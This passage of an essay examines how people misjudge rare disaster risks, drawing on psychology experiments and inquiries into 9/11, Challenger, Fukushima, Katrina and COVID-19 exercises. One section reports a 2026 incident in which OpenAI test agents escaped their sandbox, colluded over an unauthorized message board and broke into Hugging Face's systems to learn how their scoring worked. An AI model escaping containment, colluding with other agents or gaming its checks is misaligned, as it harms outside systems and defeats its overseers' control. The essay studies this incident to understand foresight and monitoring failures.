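Warning people about bias did not help. In a later experiment, people saw earlier answers that had been badly wrong and were asked for better ones. Those who were warned that publicity and how easy an event is to imagine distort such estimates improved on 54 percent of the answers, compared with 52 percent for those who were not warned.

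News coverage seemed an obvious source of the errors. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a study by Combs and Slovic (1979) of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. With actual death rates held constant, the correlation between people's estimates of deaths and the number each paper reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that people's concerns could also influence what newspapers print.

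News coverage of deaths is still heavily skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) examined 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of those deaths but only 7 percent of the coverage in three large news outlets. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage.

It is less certain that this coverage distorts people's estimates. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the original data and two later data sets from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much attention to dramatic causes in all three, but people overestimated those causes only in the original. The combined data favored the absence of a bias in people's estimates by about 7 to 1. The number of cases people knew of among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates better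 than media coverage did.

This weakens a claim that textbooks have repeated for decades, but the new evidence is limited too. The two later studies had only 45 and 85 participants. Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so the analysis could miss people who got the order right but greatly exaggerated the differences. His results still fit a version of the availability heuristic in which people rely on remembered cases but trust cases close to them more than cases in the news.

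When evaluators judge the likelihood of a national grid collapse that has no precedent, they cannot draw on deaths among people they know. They might rely on news and films instead, or they might take the lack of cases as a sign of safety. Studies of familiar causes of death cannot show which they are more likely to do.

### Preparing for the last flood

Floods provide some evidence of how people think about disasters worse than any they have experienced. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates reported that people on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. He thought flood control was hard to improve largely because people could not imagine floods unlike any that had occurred.

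Few Americans in flood-prone areas buy flood insurance voluntarily, according to *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked purchases nationwide before and after large floods. The number of households with insurance jumped in the year after a flood, then steadily fell back to its earlier level. *Plugging the flood insurance protection gap with behavioral economics*, from Insurance Business, reports that the increase remains statistically detectable for nine years.

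Buying insurance after a flood can be reasonable because the flood is evidence about the risk, but letting the policy lapse is harder to justify if the risk has not changed. Gallagher (2014) found that this pattern of buying and lapsing best fits people who learn sensibly from floods but forget earlier ones or have incomplete information about them. Gallagher notes that homeowners still seem less able to use information from many years ago, even though detailed risk maps summarize the danger.

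Insurance purchases also rose in places that had not flooded but received the same television stations as flooded communities. The increase there was a third as large. A flood on television can remind people to buy insurance without changing their estimate of the risk, so this result is compatible with Pachur's finding that news has little effect on estimates. People in the same television market may also have friends in the flooded towns.

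These records show whether people bought insurance, but not how large a flood they had in mind, so the evidence for an upper limit comes mainly from Kates. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 that suggests a similar problem. Dams and levees prevent the smaller floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the floods that still occur do enough damage to raise the yearly average. A reliable grid could mislead evaluators in the same way. After decades of outages lasting a few hours, they may think of a long one as lasting a day.

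### When a danger is hard to picture

Asking evaluators to imagine an event in detail can make their judgments of its likelihood worse. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students that an invented illness was spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver.

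In an experiment about a fictitious disease, students who imagined having aches and headaches from it thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about those symptoms. Students who tried to imagine an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about that symptom. The comparison with readers matters because headaches are more common than liver disease, so the symptoms alone might have affected the estimates. The proposed explanation is that people took the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that it was unlikely. The size of the effect on judgments of real hazards is uncertain, since this was a single experiment and the disease was invented.

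In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who had to recall twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the later examples were hard to find. Similarly, an evaluator asked to think of a dozen ways the power grid could collapse might struggle after the fourth and conclude that a collapse is unlikely.

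How easily people can imagine a power grid failure is a poor guide to how likely it is. Almost anyone can picture ice on a power line, but few can picture voltage rising too fast across a network, which is how the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began. If evaluators react as Sherman's students did, asking them to picture both hazards would make them judge the ice more likely and the voltage rise less likely, even though they had learned nothing new about either.

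### Added details and longer lists

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, as professional forecasters did when asked about a possible invasion of Poland.

In the best-known example, which Yudkowsky recounts, 88 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and ranked statements about her by probability. Eighty-nine percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist.

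Another experiment avoids that ambiguity. Students chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, which can only appear if the shorter one does. Even so, 65 percent of the 125 students bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its larger share of green made it look more typical of the die.

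Details can also make people pay more for less protection. In a study of business students about to travel to Thailand, one group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the entire trip. What people will pay also depends on how frightened they are, so this is less direct evidence of how people judge probability than the bets on the die.

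The conjunction fallacy is more common with some question formats than others. When Tversky and Kahneman asked in 1983 about the health of men in a survey, 65 percent of participants committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only 25 percent did when asked how many of 100 men fit each description. Developers could similarly ask how many of 1,000 winters would include a blackout.

In a related effect, known as unpacking, people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its possible causes separately. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the share of US deaths from different causes. The students' estimate for natural causes rose from 58 percent to a total of 73 percent when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Their estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32 percent to 53 percent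 when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

The true figures were about 92 percent for natural causes and 8 percent for unnatural ones, so unpacking made one estimate better and the other much worse. Unpacking raises an estimate whether it was too low or too high, and nobody knows which error evaluators make about an unprecedented blackout.

*Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing unusual examples of a category could lower the judged probability of the whole category. Leaving causes out can also lower it, as Slovic and colleagues found when they removed branches from a diagram of reasons why a car might not start.

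People may underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems when nobody lists the possible causes. Yudkowsky reports that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong. If a grid can fail in seven independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, though an evaluator may anchor on the 10 percent figure. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a series of things will all go right. If a system needs all seven of its independent safeguards to work, and each works 90 percent of the time, the chance that they all work is only 48 percent.

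### How the scenario's author influences the answer

Suppose three contractors ask people about the chance of a national blackout this winter. The first simply asks how likely one is. The second asks how likely it is that ice will bring down two lines near the capital and cause one. The third asks how likely a blackout is from ice, a cyberattack, a faulty relay, an operator's mistake or any other cause. The first and third questions describe the same event, so they should get the same answer. The ice storm is only one way for a blackout to happen, so its probability cannot be higher than that of a blackout from any cause. The experiments suggest that people would nevertheless give higher estimates to both the second and third questions than to the first.

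Evaluators will therefore tend to overestimate the likelihood of a vivid scenario and underestimate that of an abstract one, so the scenario's writer influences their answers even if every statement in it is true. If all the evaluators read the same text, this effect is part of their shared error *b*.

The period over which a risk is stated also matters. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years, if the years are independent. Insurance Business describes a proposal to tell homeowners the 30-year figure, because 30 years is the standard length of a mortgage. Homeowners are more likely to worry about the 26 percent figure, though both are correct.

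Discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who warned in the 1970s about the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to a 1978 account, people first praised the scientists for their responsibility. The most frightening scenarios then received the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The account is one observer's description and does not measure how much anyone's estimate changed. But evaluators who rate blackout scenarios all day may similarly come to see a blackout as more likely simply because they have read about so many.

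### Stated odds and experienced odds

According to the American Economic Association's (2016) summary of Gallagher's work, people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. Which they do depends partly on whether they read the odds or learned them from experience.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave two groups of students the same gambles. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other group pressed buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making a choice that counted. One gamble offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64 percent of the students who had read the odds and 28 percent of those who had sampled.

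The typical student drew only about 15 samples, seven or eight from each option. The chance of never seeing a 10 percent event in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Many students therefore chose the risky option without seeing the large loss.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined such experiments, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between the two groups was robust, though its size depended on the type of gamble. Small samples were its largest cause, but a gap remained even when the samples closely matched the true odds, so something else must also contribute.

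The later study *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Description–Experience Gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) tested four possible reasons why people might overweight rare events they read about and underweight those they experience. Considered one at a time, only the shortage of rare events in people's samples had a significant effect. A mathematical model fitted to the choices showed that people generally gave rare events too much weight even when they had learned about them by sampling, which makes the usual summary of over- and underweighting look too simple. The main problem with learning from experience may be that people never encounter the rare event, rather than that they ignore it once they have.

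Suppose the grid agent causes a national collapse in one of every 1,000 simulated winters, and each evaluator watches a different set of 100 winters. About 90 percent of the evaluators will see no collapse (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Most of the others will see one and may put the risk at 1 in 100, which is ten times too high. If everyone reports the frequency they saw, the panel's average will be about right, but the median will be zero. A majority vote on whether the agent ever causes a collapse would also be wrong.

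Driving has a similar effect outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues point out that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident, which seems to prove that they are skilled and safe.

Giving evaluators the odds would avoid the sampling problem, but for a national collapse without precedent, those odds would themselves be an estimate, open to the same influences as the evaluator's own. The researchers in the experiments knew the probabilities because they had designed the gambles. Most of the gambles also involved chances of several percent or more, so they provide little evidence about how people treat a one-in-10,000 chance.

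Even an accurate probability may stop influencing people once they have experience of their own. In *Effects of Feedback and Complexity on Repeated Decisions from Description* (Lejarraga and Gonzalez, 2011), people who saw both the stated odds and the results of their repeated choices behaved much like people who saw only the results. An evaluator who knows that the risk is one in 1,000 may still treat the grid agent as safe after watching it operate for 100 winters without incident.

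## Why were past disasters not foreseen?

Most of the experiments on judging likelihood involved small stakes. Disaster inquiries cover cases where many lives depended on foresight, and they can draw on memos, calculations and exercise plans written before the event.

Foresight can fail in three ways. A disaster is *unimagined* if nobody thought of it. It is *dismissed* if someone thought of it but the people in charge judged it too unlikely to act on. It is *neglected* if they accepted that it could well happen and still did too little. In hypothetical feedback, no evaluator sees an unimagined outcome, while a dismissed one reflects an error about likelihood. Better ratings would do little about a neglected danger, since the people in charge already knew about it.

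Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, is a fairly clear case of an unimagined disaster. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Cases this clear are hard to find among the most closely investigated disasters of recent decades.

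### Hijacked aircraft as weapons

On September 11, 2001, al Qaeda members flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, killing nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official report on the attacks, lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The report's summary, which OnTheIssues reproduces in part, calls the failure of imagination the most important.

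But the chapter also describes many people who had imagined similar attacks. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 American intelligence agencies received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. The same year Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a stolen jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington.

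Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration came closest to foreseeing the September 11 attacks. In August 1999 they listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways al Qaeda might seize a plane. They judged it an unlikely last resort because they thought the hijackers' main goal would be to free prisoners, and they would need to stay alive to negotiate. This made sense if al Qaeda wanted what earlier hijackers had wanted. Military planners made a similar assumption. They rehearsed for hijacked planes coming from overseas, which would have left time to intercept them, and they dropped a proposed exercise about an airliner hitting the Pentagon partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

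This evidence suggests that people had imagined the attack but dismissed it. The Commission uses "imagination" more broadly, and also counts the failure to grasp how many people al Qaeda might kill, and how soon, as a failure of imagination. Before 2001, the group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Even Clarke, who was among the most worried people in the government, underestimated the severity. A week before the attacks, he urged the national security adviser to picture the day after a successful strike, with "hundreds" of Americans dead.

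### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

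The record of past rockets did not support such a low figure. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An evaluator could make the same mistake by rating a national blackout as very unlikely because the grid ought never to fail.

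Forecasts of rare events are usually hard to check, but the shuttle flew often enough to test these. In 135 flights, two shuttles were lost with their crews, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses was about 39 percent if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The managers had also misread a warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the seals to a depth of a third of their radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the managers claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam the first time a bridge carries its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so they could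 not predict how deep it would go next time.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The people who decided to launch dismissed the danger, but to the engineers it must have looked neglected, because their estimate had not changed the decision.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's northeastern coast sent a tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood on ground 10 meters above the sea. The water knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

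The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. In 2008, its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site. They based this on a government body's 2002 assessment that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO's managers doubted the assessment. They asked a society of civil engineers to study the question and built no new defenses in the meantime. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

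In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and concluded that TEPCO and the regulators should have foreseen it. It found that they had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. TEPCO maintained that its estimate of a 15.7-meter tsunami was only a trial calculation, based on an earthquake it had no good reason to expect.

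Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the managers responsible had been told of a possible tsunami and given an almost exact estimate of its height, so the problem does not seem to have been a lack of imagination. They dismissed the danger if they really thought such a wave too unlikely, and neglected it if they took it seriously but put off the expense. Judges have also had trouble with this question. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of negligence because they could not have been expected to foresee such a tsunami. In a civil case in 2022, the same court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but an appeals court reversed that order in 2025.

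### Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 about 300 American officials spent a week planning for a fictional storm named Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving storm pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, more than a million people left the region, and about 60,000 died. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of the city.

Katrina is the clearest example of neglect among the four disasters. Officials in the exercise had foreseen that many people would be unable to leave and would need rescue, buses, shelter and medical care. When Katrina arrived, the plans from the exercise were still incomplete, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency had put off a follow-up session for lack of money. Thousands of people waited for days in flooded neighborhoods and overcrowded shelters. In 2006 a committee of the House of Representatives contrasted the disaster with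 September 11 in the title of its report, *A Failure of Initiative*.

The planners were wrong about how the city would flood and overestimated the deaths more than thirtyfold. In the exercise, water came over the top of the levees, while in Katrina several floodwalls gave way. Katrina killed between about 1,400 and 1,800 people, depending on the count. The toll was lower than predicted partly because more residents left in time than the exercise had assumed. But the preparations the planners called for would still have helped, because stranded families need boats however the flooding happens.

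### Missing branches

In all four cases, investigators found someone who had thought of the danger, but this does not show that people generally notice when a danger is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people do in 1978, using the diagram mentioned earlier of reasons why a car might not start. Engineers call this a fault tree. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

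Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which together had received 39 percent from the first group. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they would have assigned about 46.8 percent to "all other problems". They instead assigned 14 percent and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent.

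The researchers also tested 29 experienced car mechanics.

| Share assigned to "all other problems" | Students | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Three branches missing | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| Share that would account for the missing branches | 46.8% | 44.1% |

The mechanics recovered about two-fifths of the missing probability, and the students about a sixth. Knowing about cars seems to have helped, though there were few mechanics, and they still missed more than half of it.

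Some of this may have been reasonable trust. A person who receives a neat diagram from researchers may assume that it includes the main causes. Evaluators would probably assume the same about a developer's list of blackout scenarios. Adding an "other" category, as Kaplan and Garrick suggested, would then not be enough, because evaluators would assign it too little probability.

### Hindsight and forgotten warnings

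All of these inquiries began after the disaster, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who did not learn the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average and a Gurkha victory at 21 percent. Others read the same description with an outcome added and estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts described. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 percent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 percent.

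Hindsight bias can make an ordinary decision look negligent. Yudkowsky's chapter describes an experiment about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could get blocked and cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24 percent thought the risk was high enough to require precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had occurred, 57 percent found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight bias made almost no difference, as 56 percent still found the city negligent.

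Documents written before a disaster offer some protection against hindsight. TEPCO's engineers recorded a possible tsunami height of 15.7 meters in 2008, and later memories could not change that figure. But hindsight also determines which documents investigators look for. After a tsunami they search for tsunami calculations, and few people ask how many other alarming calculations were in the same files.

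Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens, and probably hundreds, of thousands of warnings. Collections of famous disasters leave out warnings about disasters that never happened. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

An inquiry can estimate how often a warning precedes a disaster. Officials who receive a warning need to know how often a disaster follows one, which can be a very different number. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 possible dangers leads to disaster, that an alarming memo precedes 90 percent of the disasters, and that 5 percent of the harmless dangers also produce an alarming memo. Then

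*P*(disaster | memo) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0018

or about 1 in 560. Investigators would find a memo after nine disasters out of ten, yet an official who ignored every memo would be right 559 times out of 560. Yudkowsky makes this point about Challenger. To prevent the accident, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals.

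How far this excuses people depends on the case. It is a strong defense for the officials who overlooked suicide hijacking, because they had a great many vague and conflicting reports. It is weaker for Challenger, where engineers could see damage to the seals from earlier flights, and weakest for Katrina, because hurricanes regularly strike that coast. The cost of acting also matters. Even a 1 in 560 chance of a meltdown could justify moving backup generators to higher ground, though it might not justify closing the plant.

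### The Hugging Face incident

A recent incident allows the same test of foresight about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software when agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called this the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The damage was too limited to be a catastrophe, but Booth adds that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

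People had anticipated much of the Hugging Face incident in general terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it partly to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Researchers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and OpenAI had worked on detecting it. According to The Stack, a technology news site, an OpenAI engineer told a conference audience on July 1 that models might be so eager to help that they would try to take control of the machine they ran on.

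Outsiders had also warned of something close to this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, had studied the agents that four leading developers were using internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR also flagged a risk of "collusion".

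The scale and the motive seem to have been less expected. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not included in its version of the test. Few evaluators would have proposed that scenario in advance.

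METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to rely on AI systems to read much of the material, and did not examine OpenAI's own planning, so someone there may have imagined a large group of agents cooperating in secret without METR learning of it. But the people who responded to the first signs evidently did not have this possibility in mind. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

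Other parts of the failure look like neglect. OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had complained to executives months earlier about inadequate monitoring during testing. The employees said the executives added no new protections and replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could be released on time. If that account is accurate, better foresight alone would not have prevented the failure.

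The incident therefore does not fit a single kind. A breakout was a known danger that OpenAI had only partly guarded against. But the people running the tests, at least, may not have imagined secret cooperation on this scale.

Hindsight also makes this verdict less certain. OpenAI says that some early signals should have led to a faster response, but it does not say how many similar alerts its staff investigated that summer and found harmless. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the June 27 alert should have stood out. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behavior, so the claim is weak evidence of how they would handle something unexpected.

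### Imagining that the plan has failed

One proposed remedy deliberately uses hindsight. In a premortem, a method popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. For the grid agent, developers might tell a team, "It is February, and the country has been without power for ten days. Explain how this happened." People find it easy to explain an outcome they know, so they may think of causes they would miss if asked only what might go wrong.

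In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave more reasons for an event when they were told that it had definitely happened or definitely would happen. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers measured the number and kind of reasons, but they could not check whether the reasons were correct, because there was no real outcome to compare them with. The study therefore does not support the claim, often made by advocates who cite it, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

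Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing the plan's pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as they often do, but it does not show that the premortem revealed the plan's real weaknesses. People might become less confident simply because they have spent ten minutes writing about failure, since judgments of likelihood depend too much on how easily an event comes to mind.

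A premortem also depends on what participants know. A team without a specialist in voltage control could imagine the ten-day blackout in detail and still always attribute it to ice.

### Exercises, indicators and rankings

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks. The 9/11 Commission identified four steps these methods shared: thinking about how an attack might occur, identifying signs that would precede it, looking for those signs, and preparing defenses. The Commission concluded that before 2001 nobody had really tried these methods against al Qaeda, except to analyze al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

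People who imagine a disaster can easily neglect to identify its warning signs and watch for them. The 9/11 Commission believed that an analysis from the attackers' point of view would soon have shown that they needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Suspicious flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported possible terrorist interest in flight training, and in August the authorities arrested a suspicious flight student in Minnesota, but neither event changed the government's warnings. The Commission's view partly reflects hindsight, since analysts could have chosen many other signs. Still, a blackout scenario is more useful if it also specifies what the grid's instruments would show an hour beforehand and who must then take control from the AI agent.

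OpenAI adopted a rule like this after the Hugging Face incident. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to imagine the disaster before they act. The rule works only for behavior the monitors can detect, and too many false alarms would make it disruptive to follow.

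Exercises before the COVID-19 pandemic had mixed results. In 2019 the US government rehearsed its response to an imagined flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise revealed confusion about which agencies were in charge and shortages of medical supplies, and both problems returned in 2020. Britain had held a flu exercise in 2016, and its official COVID-19 inquiry later concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In December 2019, South Korean health officials rehearsed their response to an outbreak of an unknown coronavirus brought back from China. They later said this saved them time in developing tests. But South Korea had also suffered a deadly coronavirus outbreak in 2015 and changed its laws afterward, so the exercise may have helped only a little.

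Experts had also tried to predict which countries would cope best with a pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their preparedness and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both later had more COVID-19 deaths per capita than many countries ranked below them. A 2022 study of 177 countries by Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor.

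A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues was more favorable to the index. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and to count their deaths more completely. After adjusting for these differences, the study found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. The scores therefore probably contained useful information about laboratories, hospitals and plans. They were a poor guide to whether a government would use these resources, which an inventory could not show. The index's creators gave the average country 40 points out of 100 and warned that none was fully prepared, so they did not overstate preparedness overall.

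## Do experts and trained forecasters see further?

The specialists who ranked countries by preparedness could count laboratories and plans, but their ranking poorly predicted what happened in 2020. Developers who want to know how likely the grid agent is to cause a national blackout might still get better estimates from specialists than from ordinary evaluators. They could also ask people with a record of accurate forecasts, whatever the subject. Researchers have tested both groups, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

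### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent can score as follows:

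- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best average score if they state the probabilities they really believe.

The Brier score works poorly for rare events. Suppose each of several thousand regional grids has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing this year. A forecaster who knows this and says 0.1 percent for every grid can expect an average score of 0.000999, while someone who has never considered a collapse and says zero can expect 0.001. Chance variation would easily hide this difference of one millionth. Another common rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens, but this reveals the mistake only after a grid has collapsed.

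Developers might still use scores on ordinary questions to decide whom to trust about rare events. The obvious candidates are "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments mostly asked political and economic questions with answers due within two years. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a finding that superforecasters tend to forecast to the nearest percentage point, while most people use multiples of ten. But telling a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk requires units far smaller than one percent, and superforecasters have had almost no feedback on forecasts that fine.

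### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of future biological catastrophes, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organizers merged the groups, and everyone debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

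In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction included the population falling below 5,000. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, and only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

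| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the forecasts partly reflected a general view of how fragile the world is.

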